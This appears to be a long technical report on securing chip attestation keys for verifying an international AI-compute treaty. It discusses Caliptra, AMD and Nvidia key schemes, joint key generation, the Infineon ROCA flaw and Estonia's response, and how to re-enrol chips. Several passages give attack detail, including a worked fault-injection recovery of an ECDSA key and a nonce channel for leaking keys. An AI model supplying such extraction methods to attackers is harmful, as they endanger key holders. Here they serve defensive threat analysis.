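The most open design is Caliptra, a small security block that AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia started and that chipmakers can build into processors, graphics chips and network cards. CHIPS Alliance, an open-source hardware consortium, publishes the specification, *Caliptra*. Each chip uses the DICE method to derive its identity from a secret in its fuses. The identity has two key pairs, one for ECDSA P-384 and one for ML-DSA-87, a newer signature method meant to withstand quantum computers.

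The factory can fill the fuses with a secret drawn from the chip's own noise source, one supplied by an outside machine, or one the chip makes by combining its own random numbers with a value supplied during manufacturing. The specification gives the secret's length as 384 bits in one passage and 512 in another, while the start-up code's documentation, also from CHIPS Alliance, gives 512. Either length is ample if the bits are random. The fuses hold the secret in scrambled form, but the key that unscrambles it is part of the circuit design and is shared by a whole class of chips, so a host that designed the chip would know that key.

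CHIPS Alliance acknowledges that equipment that loads the secret might leak it or give several chips the same one. Someone between the chip and the factory's certificate authority could also submit their own key and receive a genuine certificate for it. In the procedure in its *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide*, the chip therefore attaches an authentication code to its request, and the signing machine checks the code before signing. The design's threat model excludes attacks that open the chip's package and attacks on the factory's security, but a treaty host might attempt both.

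Caliptra's most useful feature for a treaty is field entropy, which the owner adds after delivery:

1. The owner instructs the chip to burn new random bits into one of two 16-byte slots of fuses.
2. At the next start-up, the chip derives a new key from the factory secret and the added bits.
3. The factory identity key vouches for the new key, and the owner records it.
4. From then on the owner trusts only the recorded key, even if the factory identity key vouches for another.

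This protects against someone who copied the factory secret before delivery, but only if that person cannot intercept the first exchange, when they could still impersonate the chip.

Under a treaty, the owner is the host. If the host fills both slots, the new bits protect it against the manufacturer and its rivals but do not protect the inspector. The inspector could fill one slot instead, but could not confirm that the chip used those bits, because the new public key would look just as random if the chip had ignored them.

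AMD's server processors sign reports about virtual machines with a Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK). According to *AMD SEV PKI*, documentation from the cloud security company enclaive, the processor derives this P-384 key from its firmware versions and a seed unique to the chip. AMD certifies a separate key for each physical processor and set of firmware, as IETF's *AMD Key Distribution Service* explains. Customers can download the certificates through an interface set out in AMD's *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) Certificate and KDS Interface Specification* (2025). To certify a key for new firmware on a chip in a distant data centre, AMD has to know the key's public half. The simplest explanation is that AMD keeps each chip's seed, or something computed from it, and so could sign as any of its chips. An inspector should ask AMD whether this is so.

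AMD certainly holds the seeds for the Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK), the alternative to the VCEK. It keeps a separate set for each enrolled cloud provider in its key distribution system. AMD's *Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK) Certificate Definition* (2023) describes that system as hardware security modules (hardened computers that store keys) and supporting equipment. Because each seed belongs to a provider and not to a chip, a VLEK signature cannot be used to match a processor to a registry, so a treaty should require VCEK signatures.

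Nvidia publishes more about its network equipment than about its graphics processors. Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* covers the NVLink 6 switch chip and several network cards. For switch systems, Nvidia states that private keys are "only known to and accessible by the attesting entities themselves", meaning the parts that sign. The TPM in a switch tray arrives with its attestation key already in place, and Nvidia runs a certificate authority for each factory. This is consistent with Nvidia's statement if the TPM made the key itself, but Gemalto's contract contained much the same promise. The BlueField-3 processor follows the DICE pattern and makes further certificates at start-up containing fingerprints of its configuration and firmware.

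Nvidia has described burning a private key into the fuses of each H100, a graphics processor used to train AI models. A reviewer would need to know whether the chip or a factory machine generated that key. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) identifies the lack of public specifications as a main obstacle to analysing Nvidia's confidential computing, and reconstructs the attestation process from scattered sources.

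### Mixing several random sources

Caliptra's option of combining two random values is the simplest way to protect a key from a bad generator. The usual method is exclusive or (XOR), which compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 where they differ and 0 where they match. Suppose a faulty chip contributes 11111111, as AMD's Zen 2 processors would have done, and the inspector contributes 01101001. The result is 10010110. Someone who knows about the fault but not the inspector's number cannot predict the result, because each possible result comes from a different inspector's number and all of those numbers are equally likely.

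However, the inspector now knows the whole secret, because the chip's half was predictable. If the host contributed a third number, neither the inspector nor the host could work out the secret alone, even if the chip's generator had failed.

Mixing also fails if a contributor can wait to see the others' numbers. A sabotaged chip that contributes last could choose the value that makes the XOR come out as its designer wants. Hashing the numbers together makes this harder, but a chip that tries about a million candidates can still force 20 chosen bits of the result. The remedy is for the chip to commit to its number before it receives the others, by publishing a hash that fixes the number without revealing it.

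### Signing without fresh random numbers

If a chip signs with predictable nonces, an attacker can soon recover its identity key, even if the key was generated properly. RFC 6979, an internet standard that Thomas Pornin published in 2013, removes the need for random numbers in ECDSA signing. The chip feeds its private key and the hash of the message through a keyed hash function and uses the output as the nonce. Different messages give unrelated nonces, and nobody without the key can predict them. NIST's current signature standard allows this method.

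It has a weakness that matters when the chip's owner is the adversary. If the host sends the same challenge twice, the chip uses the same nonce twice. That is normally harmless because the two signatures are identical. But suppose that during the second one the host briefly lowers the chip's voltage, so that the chip miscalculates r. In the earlier toy example modulo 101, the message was z = 30 and the correct signature was r = 5, s = 93. If the disturbed chip computes r′ = 8 instead, its signature comes out with s′ = 48. The nonce is the same in both equations, so it cancels, leaving

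d = z·(s − s′) / (r·s′ − r′·s)

The top is 30 × 45 = 1,350, which leaves 37 modulo 101. The bottom is 240 − 744 = −504, which leaves 1. So the private key is d = 37.

Hedged signing closes this gap by hashing a fresh random number together with the private key and message. If the generator works, a repeated message gets a new nonce and the attack fails. If the generator is stuck, the scheme behaves like RFC 6979, which is still safe against anyone who cannot disturb the chip. The host therefore has to defeat the generator and disturb the chip at the same time. NIST's 2024 standard for ML-DSA makes the hedged form the default.

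With hedging, though, an inspector can't test a sample chip by having it sign the same message twice, because the signatures would differ whether the chip was hedging properly or drawing its nonces from a bad generator. A sabotaged chip could also use the random input to leak its private key. For each signature, it could try random numbers until the last bit of the signature matched the next bit of the key, with the key bits scrambled so that only the saboteur could read them. This would take two tries per signature on average. A 384-bit key would leak in 384 signatures, or under three days of location checks at ten-minute intervals.

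For a treaty, a counter that never repeats would be better than a random number. Signing the same message again uses a new nonce, and there is no choice of nonce that could be exploited. An inspector who knows a sample chip's key can also recompute every signature. The chip has to store the counter where the host cannot reset it.

No method of choosing nonces protects against leaks like EUCLEAK, and some leaks can be exploited without a probe. *TPM-FAIL* (2020) describes recovering a server's private key over a network by timing 45,000 logins. A chip that signed a location check every ten minutes would produce more signatures than that in a year.

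### Sharing the making of an RSA key

Several years before he reported the breach, Parsovs was working on Estonia's underlying problem, a card issuer that cardholders could not trust. His slide talk *Identity Card Key Generation in the Malicious Card Issuer Model* (2014) describes ways for the card and its holder to generate a key together. One uses four primes instead of two. The card generates two, the holder generates two and loads them into the card, and the public key is the product of all four.

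With tiny numbers, the card might choose 11 and 17 and the holder 13 and 23, giving a public key of 55,913. An issuer who knows the card's primes can divide by 187, but still has to factor the remaining 299. At full size, the public key has 4,096 bits. The issuer and the holder each face an ordinary 2,048-bit RSA problem, and everyone else faces the full 4,096 bits. According to Parsovs, checking a signature takes four times as much work as with a 2,048-bit key, and making one takes twice as much.

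In a treaty, the inspector would have to supply the second pair of primes, because a host that supplied them could divide them out and attack the product of the chip's primes. If an inspector's two primes had been multiplied with Infineon's flawed ones, an attacker using Coppersmith's method would have had to know the remainder of an Infineon prime modulo a number of at least 768 bits. The same minimum applies to the 3,072-bit keys made by Infineon's library, which take far too much computation to break. The host therefore could not have exploited the flaw, even though it would still have been present in Infineon's primes.

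The four-prime scheme takes little extra time because each side works alone. Methods in which both sides influence every prime are much slower. Parsovs cites 15 minutes on a desktop processor for one such method, and estimates more than 40 minutes on a home router for another, in which the card also proves that it used the holder's random numbers. Those figures are from 2014 and newer hardware would be faster, but a factory would have to repeat the work for every chip.

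### A shared elliptic-curve key for host and inspector

Elliptic-curve keys are much easier to share, because the sum of several private keys is the private key for the sum of their public keys. *A Touch of Evil* (Mavroudis, Cvrcek and colleagues, 2017) uses this to build a signing device from untrusted chips. Each chip makes a random share and computes the matching public point. The chips exchange hashes of their points, then the points themselves, and check each point against its hash. The sum of the points is the device's public key. Nobody can compute the private key without every share.

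The same arithmetic would let a host and an inspector contribute to one processor's identity key:

1. The chip draws a random share c, computes its public point C, and publishes a hash of C.
2. The inspector draws a share i and the host draws a share h. They publish the public points I and H.
3. The chip reveals C, and both parties check it against the hash.
4. The inspector and the host each pass their secret share to the chip over a private link. The chip checks that each share matches its published point.
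5. The chip adds the three shares to get its private key, and signs a test message.
6. The inspector adds C, I and H, checks that the test signature matches the total, and enters the total in the registry.

A toy version uses powers of 5 modulo 23, with multiplication in place of point addition. If the chip draws 3, the inspector 9 and the host 7, their public values are 10, 11 and 17. The product of these values is 1,870, which leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 23. The private key is 3 + 9 + 7 = 19, and 5¹⁹ leaves the same remainder. The inspector can therefore confirm that its share is in the finished key without learning the key. Caliptra's field entropy does not allow this check.

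The chip has to commit to its share before it learns the others. Otherwise, a sabotaged chip could choose its share so that the total equals a number its designer could predict, and the inspector's check would still succeed.

| What goes wrong | Can the host compute the key? | Can the inspector? |
|---|---|---|
| The chip's generator is predictable, or its maker keeps a copy of c | No, it lacks the inspector's share | No, it lacks the host's share |
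| The host obtains the inspector's share | No, it lacks the chip's share | No |
| The inspector obtains the host's share | No | No, it lacks the chip's share |
| The chip's generator is predictable and the host obtains the inspector's share | Yes | No |
| The chip signs with predictable nonces | Yes | Yes |
| The chip leaks the finished key | Yes | Yes, if it can read the leak |

The scheme survives any one of the failures in the first three rows. It does not survive the fifth, which is also a single failure. One bad generator could cause both the first and the fifth, so a shared key also needs derived nonces.

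To keep its share private in step 4, the inspector should load it into the chip by cable, in a room the inspector controls, before the host takes delivery. If the share were instead encrypted and sent over a network, the chip would need a key to decrypt it. A chip with a predictable generator would have a predictable key, so the host could intercept the share and read it.

### What sharing costs

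The elliptic-curve version takes little computing time. If the exchange took one second per chip, one production line could handle a million chips in about 12 days. Joint RSA generation at 15 minutes per key would take a single machine more than 28 years for the same number of chips.

Changing the interfaces would take more work. Chips would need a command that accepts a key share, and the Estonian cards show how dangerous it can be to let a command accept key material. The command should work only once, and only add to a share the chip has already committed to. A P-384 share takes 384 bits, but Caliptra's two field entropy slots hold 256 bits in total, so the chip would need more fuse space. The inspector's contribution also has to go into the attestation keys. A DICE chip derives these from its fused secret, so a jointly generated identity key above them would not help if the host knew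 that secret.

The method does not work for ML-DSA, whose private keys have a special form that adding shares would disturb. A treaty could instead require signatures from two separate keys, another option Parsovs lists. He noted that this would require changes to protocols, standards and legislation. Those changes are a serious obstacle for a national identity card but a smaller one for a new agreement, because its parties have to write their own rules anyway.

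Sharing also gives the inspector secrets to guard. It would hold a million shares, and the secrecy of each one matters if that chip's generator turns out to be bad. The inspector should destroy the shares once the chips have passed their test. The host would also have to let foreign inspectors into the factory while it loads its most sensitive data.

### When the chip leaks the finished key

After step 5, one chip holds the complete private key. Making the key jointly does not prevent that chip from leaking it through signatures or by radio, or prevent someone from extracting it with a laboratory probe. Parsovs listed leaks through signatures among the things a malicious issuer could do.

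Mavroudis and colleagues avoid the problem by never putting the shares together. They use Schnorr signatures, which are related to ECDSA but let each chip sign with its own share, and anyone can add the partial signatures into a complete one. Each chip derives its nonces from a stored secret and a counter, and will not use the same counter value twice. Their prototype has 120 smartcard chips in 40 groups of three, with each group drawn from three manufacturers, and sharing the work adds less than 1% to the signing time. If each manufacturer independently had a 10% chance of being compromised, all three chips in a group would be compromised with a probability of 1 in 1,000. The manufacturers may not be independent, however, since Infineon's library turned up in products from many brands.

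Their security proof covers only a small, fixed number of signatures. In 2021 Fabrice Benhamouda and colleagues showed how to forge signatures in several related schemes by opening a few hundred signing sessions at once. FROST, published as RFC 9591 in 2024, resists that attack and would be a better basis for a treaty. Current processors sign with ECDSA, which is much harder to split among several devices because it divides by the nonce, so they would need new firmware and perhaps new hardware to use FROST.

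Split signing is already in everyday use. Estonia's Smart-ID service keeps one part of each user's key on the phone and the other in a server's security module, and its signatures have had the same legal force as the identity card's since 2018, according to the University of Tartu notes. However, Parsovs thought applying such schemes to the cards would need significant further research.

In a data centre, the second share could sit in a small device that the inspector supplies and mounts beside the processor. A rival with the processor's share could no longer forge a report, and the inspector could not forge one either if the host kept the processor's share secret. The host would be harder to stop, because if the processor leaked its share, the host could move the processor abroad, leave the inspector's device in the rack and use an ordinary computer to produce the processor's half of each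 signature. The signatures would then show only that the device was still in the rack, so the inspector would have to seal the device to the processor and visit to check the seal.

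## Acting on a flaw found after the chips are deployed

Making keys jointly lowers the risk that a chip goes into service with a weak key, but researchers will still find some flaws afterwards. The treaty parties then have to decide whom to tell, which old reports still count, and how to give the chips new keys. The response to Infineon's RSA flaw is the best precedent, because the flaw affected many products and Estonia's authorities published an account of their repair.

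### Who knew about the Infineon flaw, and when

The discoverers gave Infineon eight months before they went public, and in that time the news spread unevenly.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| End of January 2017 | University researchers find the flaw |
| 1 February | They tell Infineon |
| May | Infineon issues an official notification, according to Estonian experts |
| Summer | Austria cancels certificates issued before 9 June and sends other EU states a general warning |
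| 30 August | The researchers tell Estonia |
| 5 September | Estonia tells the public |
| 10 October | Microsoft, Google and others publish warnings about TPMs |
| 16 October | The researchers announce the flaw and release a test for it |
| 25 October | Estonia releases an update for its cards |
| 30 October | The researchers publish the full attack |
| 3 November | Estonia suspends the certificates of 760,000 cards |
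| 1 April 2018 | Estonia revokes the certificates that nobody has renewed |

The May entry comes from Valtna-Dvořák (2020), *ROCA Vulnerability and State-Provided Electronic Identification*, a master's thesis based on interviews with 41 people who handled the case. Some of them alleged that large customers such as Google were already replacing their cards in May. They had a grievance against the supplier, so the claim needs other support. For Google there is some, because CERT/CC lists only Chrome OS versions before 60 as affected. Google released version 60 that summer, so it probably knew about the flaw before Estonia did.

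Estonia missed an earlier chance to learn of the flaw. Postimees' *Vulnerability discovered in spring kept quiet* reports that Austria's warning mentioned the RSA algorithm and a cryptographic library, but Estonia's Information System Authority (RIA) decided that the warning did not concern the Estonian card. A representative of Gemalto, which made the cards, claimed to have told Estonia in June, but the authorities replied that the information had been very vague.

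The people Valtna-Dvořák studied had two explanations for the manufacturer's silence. Estonia may have been too small a customer to matter, or the company may have kept quiet until it had a fix, to protect both its reputation and its customers. The researchers eventually reached RIA through personal contacts. RIA's *Estonia Offers Recommendations in the Light of eID Vulnerability* (2018) concluded that official channels had failed because they were designed for incidents that had already done harm.

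### How Estonia replaced its keys

Estonia's first public notice, RIA's *Possible Security Vulnerability Detected in the Estonian ID-card Chip* (2017), called the risk theoretical. The agency then had to choose between replacing the cards and replacing only their keys.

Replacing the cards would have taken at least a year, according to *Solving the Estonian ID-card Case*, an account by Cybernetica, an Estonian security company that worked on the repair. The government would have had to choose a chip, write and certify its software, buy the cards and hand them out through a few police offices.

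Replacing the keys was quicker, but Estonian law on digital signatures required the card to make its own. This ruled out the simplest workaround, making sound RSA keys on a computer and loading them onto the card. The chip also could not make 3,072-bit RSA keys. The flaw did not affect the chip's elliptic-curve library, so the engineers moved every card to elliptic-curve keys. They chose the P-384 curve mainly because operating systems and applications already supported it. RIA thinks the damage would have been much worse if the card had not held several cryptographic libraries.

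Drivers, websites and the file encryption program all assumed RSA, so they needed changes as well as the card software. Estonia had a system for updating cards over the internet, which, according to notes from the University of Tartu, it had used for two earlier rounds of certificate replacement. But the system could handle only about 1,000 cards at a time, according to *RIA*, an ERR News report on the update's release.

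When the researchers announced the flaw on 16 October, the police still saw no reason to suspend any certificates, according to RIA's *Study Summary Reveals No New Information Regarding ID Card*. Two and a half weeks later, the government changed its mind. Prime Minister Jüri Ratas said that nobody had reported a stolen identity but that the threat "has become real", according to AFP's *Estonia blocks electronic ID cards over identity-theft risk* (2017). Only about 40,000 holders had renewed their certificates by then.

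Renewal had opened to everyone on 31 October and immediately ran into technical problems, according to RIA's *Estonia resolves its ID-card crisis* (2017). Valtna-Dvořák writes that the authorities launched renewal without testing, but ERR News mentions a trial phase. Estonia had eight weeks between hearing of the flaw and releasing the update, so any trial must have been short. The police extended their opening hours and set up weekend counters in shopping centres. By 8 December, 327,000 people had renewed.

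According to RIA's *The majority of electronically used ID-cards were renewed* (2018), holders had renewed 494,000 cards by the end of March, about 95% of those in electronic use. Estonia then revoked the certificates of almost 300,000 other cards, most of which nobody had used electronically for a year.

Estonia could suspend a certificate and let the holder renew it later, while other countries revoked theirs outright. Estonia's Information System Authority (RIA) says it knows of no case of abuse, but this is weak evidence that none occurred, because a signature made with a stolen key looks the same as a legitimate one.

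The method also relied on cardholders' cooperation. Estonians wanted working cards, so blocking the cards gave people a reason to renew. But a treaty host might welcome the suspension of its chips' keys if that meant fewer checks in the meantime.

### TPMs, and devices that nobody could repair

Infineon wrote new firmware for its TPMs, the chips that sign reports on a computer's state, and computer makers adapted it to their models. As a stopgap, Microsoft's Windows update of 10 October let Windows make some keys in software instead of in the TPM.

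New firmware did not repair old keys. The owner also had to clear the TPM so that it made a new storage root key, the key that encrypts all the others. Every key encrypted under the old one was lost, including login keys and attestation keys. Users of BitLocker, Microsoft's disk encryption, had to suspend it first or have their recovery key ready. On Chromebooks, the update erased the user's local files. Anyone who had already copied the old encrypted keys could still decrypt them by factoring the old storage root key.

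A cleared TPM can get a new attestation key remotely if its permanent endorsement key is as sound as Infineon says. Nemec and colleagues point out that an attacker who factored an endorsement key could make a new key pair outside the TPM and have other systems trust it. They thought that replacing only the chip was impractical and that organisations would have to replace the whole laptop.

Some devices could not take new firmware. Yubico does not allow changes to the firmware of its YubiKey 4, so it offered free replacements, according to Linux Weekly News. Gemalto stopped selling one affected type of access card in September 2017, but many companies still used it, one of the researchers told The Register (*ROCA round the lock*, 2017). A library in a chip's read-only memory stays there for as long as the chip is in use.

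A treaty should therefore require chips whose key-generation code can be replaced. A host that can sign its own firmware could also replace that code, so the chip should accept an update only if both the manufacturer and the inspector have signed it.

### Why some flaws surface in days and others in years

The Infineon flaw took years to find, while the fault in AMD's first Zen 2 desktop processors took less than a week. The Zen 5 fault falls in between.

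| | Infineon's RSALib | Zen 2 (Ryzen 3000) | Zen 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In products from | 2012 at the latest | July 2019 | Mid-2024 |
| Time to the first report | More than four years | Less than a week | More than a year |
| What users noticed | Nothing | Linux and a popular game would not start | Little or nothing in normal use |
| Who found it | University researchers comparing keys | Reviewers and users whose computers failed | A Linux developer running a stress test |
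| Time from report to repair | About eight months for TPMs, nearly nine for Estonia's cards | Days for AMD's fix, about five weeks for ASUS's updates | 12 days for the main server chips, up to ten weeks for others |
| Did old keys stay weak? | Yes, until the owner replaced them | Yes, if a program had made them directly from RDRAND | Yes, if a program had made them from the faulty reads |

Recent versions of Linux failed to start on Ryzen 3000 processors because of the flawed random number generator, so every owner who installed such a version tested the generator without meaning to. This was partly luck, because older versions started normally. If AMD had released the processors a year or two earlier, the fault might have lasted much longer.

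Infineon's keys worked for signing and decryption and passed every compatibility check, so no customer had a reason to complain. To find the flaw, somebody had to collect and compare a large number of keys for a reason unrelated to using them.

Flaws with visible symptoms may not be fixed quickly either. Linux developers took nearly five years to work around a flaw that stopped older AMD chips from producing random numbers after waking from sleep.

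Public interest also tends to end once the generator is repaired, before anybody has dealt with the keys made using the flawed version. AMD's bulletin on Zen 5 lists firmware versions, release dates and three software workarounds, but it contains no advice on replacing keys that programs made before the update.

As with Infineon's weak keys, a weak attestation key would produce valid signatures and the data centre would run normally. The party most likely to notice the weakness might be a host that benefits from it. This is a concern for verification features that chipmakers add in a hurry, for example if governments agree on limits and want checks working within months. If such flaws took five years to surface on average, with a constant chance of discovery, a one-year trial would reveal fewer than one in five. Three cases are too few to establish the average, but a trial that finds no flaw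 is poor evidence that the keys are strong.

Using an old component instead of a new one helps only if outsiders have been able to study it. RSALib was on sale for years before its flaw was found, and the timing leak in Infineon's elliptic-curve code went unnoticed for 14 years. The parties could help researchers find flaws sooner by publishing the key-generation method, giving them sample chips that export their private keys, and paying for any flaw they find. Until researchers have studied the chips for some time, inspectors should keep making physical visits as often as they would need to if the chips had no keys.

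### Who should hear first

Delaying publication of a flaw normally protects users, because the manufacturer can prepare a repair before others learn of it. But a treaty host is both the user and a possible attacker, so a delay may give it time to exploit the flaw. Suppose Infineon had made a host's chips and told the host about the flaw in February 2017, while the inspector learned of it only from the public announcement eight months later. With 100,000 processor cores, the host could have computed about 1,000 private keys in that time.

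Every party should hear of a flaw on the same day. A manufacturer that learns of one should have to tell the inspectorate and all the governments at the same time, and researchers should be able to report directly to the inspectorate. The first report of the Zen 5 fault was public, which is usually considered bad practice, but it gave nobody a head start.

There are good arguments against telling everyone early. RIA estimates that the Infineon flaw affected at least a billion chips, in passports, driving licences and access cards as well as computers. A warning to dozens of governments would have leaked, and criminals could have attacked products that had nothing to do with a treaty. Even a careful warning reveals a lot. Bernstein and Lange rebuilt the attack in about a week, and Linux Weekly News notes that the word "Coppersmith" in the title of the unpublished paper confirmed that they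 were on the right track.

The inspectorate can reduce this harm by keeping the test to itself, running it on its registry of public keys, and giving the parties only a list of affected chips. The host would still learn that its chips were weak and might work out why, so the inspectorate should suspend the keys and stop all movement of the affected chips in the message that lists them. The full details could follow after a fixed time. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for security flaws, normally allows 90 days. Petr Švenda, one of the discoverers of the Infineon flaw, told Linux Weekly News that the main reason for publishing the details was to force companies to act. A publication deadline also does this.

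The treaty also has to define what counts as a flaw. Estonia had rules for emergencies, but nobody had broken into a card, so Valtna-Dvořák's interviewees called the case a "non-incident" for which neither Estonian nor European law offered suitable tools. Vaba Eesti Sõna, an Estonian-language newspaper, reported the argument that a theoretical risk did not justify revoking certificates and only a cracked card would. Under a treaty, that standard would mean waiting for evidence that a successful forger would not leave. The trigger for action should be a credible method of computing the keys, whether or not anybody has used it.

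If the threshold for suspending chips' reports is low, a host could invent a flaw to have its own chips' reports suspended, and a rival could invent one to get its inspectors into the host's data centre. Two rules would limit such false claims. Suspension should always bring more physical inspection, so that the host gains nothing from it. Anyone who claims that a flaw exists should also have to prove it to a neutral laboratory by recovering a sample chip's private key from its public key. The claimant would not have to reveal the method. For a 2,048-bit Infineon key, the test would have taken about 3,700 processor cores a week on average, which a government or a large company could easily supply.

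Warnings also have to reach someone who can recognise that they apply. RIA set aside Austria's message because the message did not name the Estonian product. Earlier in 2017, according to Valtna-Dvořák, the Estonian state asked its institutions which services depended on the identity card. Only one reported even a mild dependency, but many turned out to depend on it heavily. The inspectorate's registry should therefore record each chip's library and firmware versions as well as its public key, so that a search for affected chips takes minutes.

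### What to do with the old reports

When a key comes under suspicion, every report it has signed does too. Estonia avoided this problem for documents because legally binding signatures there carry a time-stamp. Cybernetica explains that the stamp proves a signature was made before the flaw became public.

Trusting reports time-stamped before the flaw was announced works only if nobody could have exploited it earlier. For Infineon's flaw, October 2017 is the latest defensible cut-off, since Infineon knew in February and the telltale remainders had been public since 2016. A host that made its own chips could have known from the day it designed them. The inspector should therefore discount every report signed with an affected key since the chip entered service. Time-stamps still protect against forgeries that outsiders make later.

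Discounting a report does not mean treating it as false. Other evidence, such as a site visit that month or power readings that fit the report, keeps its value. A report that was the only evidence of what a chip computed is worth little, but the host may be able to replace it. If the host kept the code and data from a declared training run, the inspector could repeat a randomly chosen stretch of the run on trusted machines and compare the results. The treaty should require hosts to keep those files for several years, because an honest host would otherwise have no way to clear itself.

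Some flaws affect only part of the archive. If a fault in the random number generator began with one firmware version, reports signed with RSA are suspect only if the chip made its key under that version. If an ECDSA key signed even a few reports with predictable nonces, all its reports are suspect, including those from before the fault, because anyone who recovers the key can forge reports with old dates.

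### Giving the chips new keys

A weak key can't safely be used to sign its own replacement, because anyone who has computed the old private key can sign a new key too. Suppose the host has computed the old private key of a chip that it has moved abroad. It makes a new key pair on an ordinary computer, signs the new public key with the old private key and sends it to the inspector. The signature is valid, so the inspector enters the new key in the registry. The host now holds a strong private key registered to the missing chip, and can use it to pass every later check on that chip.

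An inspector cannot rely on a key that may be forged to authenticate its replacement, and so needs evidence the flaw does not affect. The easiest source is a sound key higher in the chip's key hierarchy. Infineon's endorsement keys would have worked, and new attestation keys could then have been issued over a network within minutes. A second identity key would also work if it was made by a different method and did not share an origin with the first. Caliptra's two key pairs would not qualify, because both come from the same fused secret.

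If no sound key is left, inspectors have to go to the chips. At each one, an inspector would:

1. Compare the serial number, the markings and any seal with the registry.
2. Disconnect the server from the host's network and load the repaired firmware from the inspector's own equipment.
3. Run a short computation that only that model of processor could finish in time, to rule out a cheap substitute.
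4. Have the chip make a new key, with shares from the inspector and the host.
5. Enter the new public key in the registry, delete the old one and attach a new seal.

Tee and Happel's timing fingerprint could strengthen the first step if the manufacturer had recorded it before sale. Their trial was small, so the fingerprint can support the other evidence but not replace it.

The host might present one chip twice by moving it overnight to a rack that the inspectors have not reached. Each chip should therefore hold only one identity key and erase it when it makes another. After the last visit, the inspectors send a challenge for every new key at the same moment. If the host presented a chip twice, the chip has erased its first key and cannot answer the challenge for that key.

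Re-enrolment can also introduce a new flaw. According to ID.ee's *The PBGB will replace nearly 12,500 ID-cards*, the Estonian cards with keys made outside the chip got those keys during renewal at police offices. An inspector in a hurry might also accept keys made outside the chip. The new keys need the same screening as the old ones, and the repaired firmware needs the same tests as a new product.

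If a chip's weak secret is stored in fuses that can be set only once, and the chip has no spare fuses, it cannot take a new key and the host has to replace the processor. Replacing 100,000 processors at an assumed $30,000 each would cost $3 billion, and a host facing that bill would dispute the flaw for as long as it could. Spare fuses for a second secret cost far less, so the treaty should require them.

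### How long re-enrolment takes

If 100,000 chips are affected and each takes four minutes, the work takes about 6,667 hours. Twenty inspectors working eight hours a day would need about 42 days, or more than eight weeks with weekends off. The same team would need well over a year for a million chips.

Four minutes per chip is a short time for the five steps above. But AI servers commonly hold eight processors, and an inspector could work on a whole server at once, which would allow 32 minutes per server. The host would lose little computing, since each chip would be out of use for 32 minutes in 42 days, or about 0.05% of the time.

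The 42 days start only when a repair is ready to install. Estonia took eight weeks to write its repair, even though the engineers already knew the card and an alternative library was already on it. At that rate, the parties would go about 14 weeks without reports they could trust. They could save most of the first eight weeks by writing the replacement in advance, or by putting a second, separately designed method of key generation on the chip from the start and practising the switch on a few hundred chips each year. Estonia's update system had worked in two earlier rounds, but it was not ready for so many cards at once.

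Inspectors can detect cheating long before they have checked every chip. If the host has moved 1,000 of the 100,000 chips, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one, and 20 inspectors can check that many in about an hour. If the host has moved only 100, the 2,400 chips checked on the first day have about a 91% chance of including one. The inspectors should therefore check the chips in a random order and keep that order secret.

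These odds assume that the host has no time to bring the chips back. Estonia could safely announce its suspension a day ahead because its cardholders had nothing to bring back. Treaty inspectors should already be on their way when the notice goes out, so the agreement has to give them standing permission to enter, with visas and transport arranged beforehand.

The parties should also agree in advance on who pays for repairs. According to Postimees, Estonia paid for its own update and then claimed nearly €20 million from Gemalto. A government can dispute the cost with its supplier after the repair, but a treaty host could delay inspections while it disputes who should pay.
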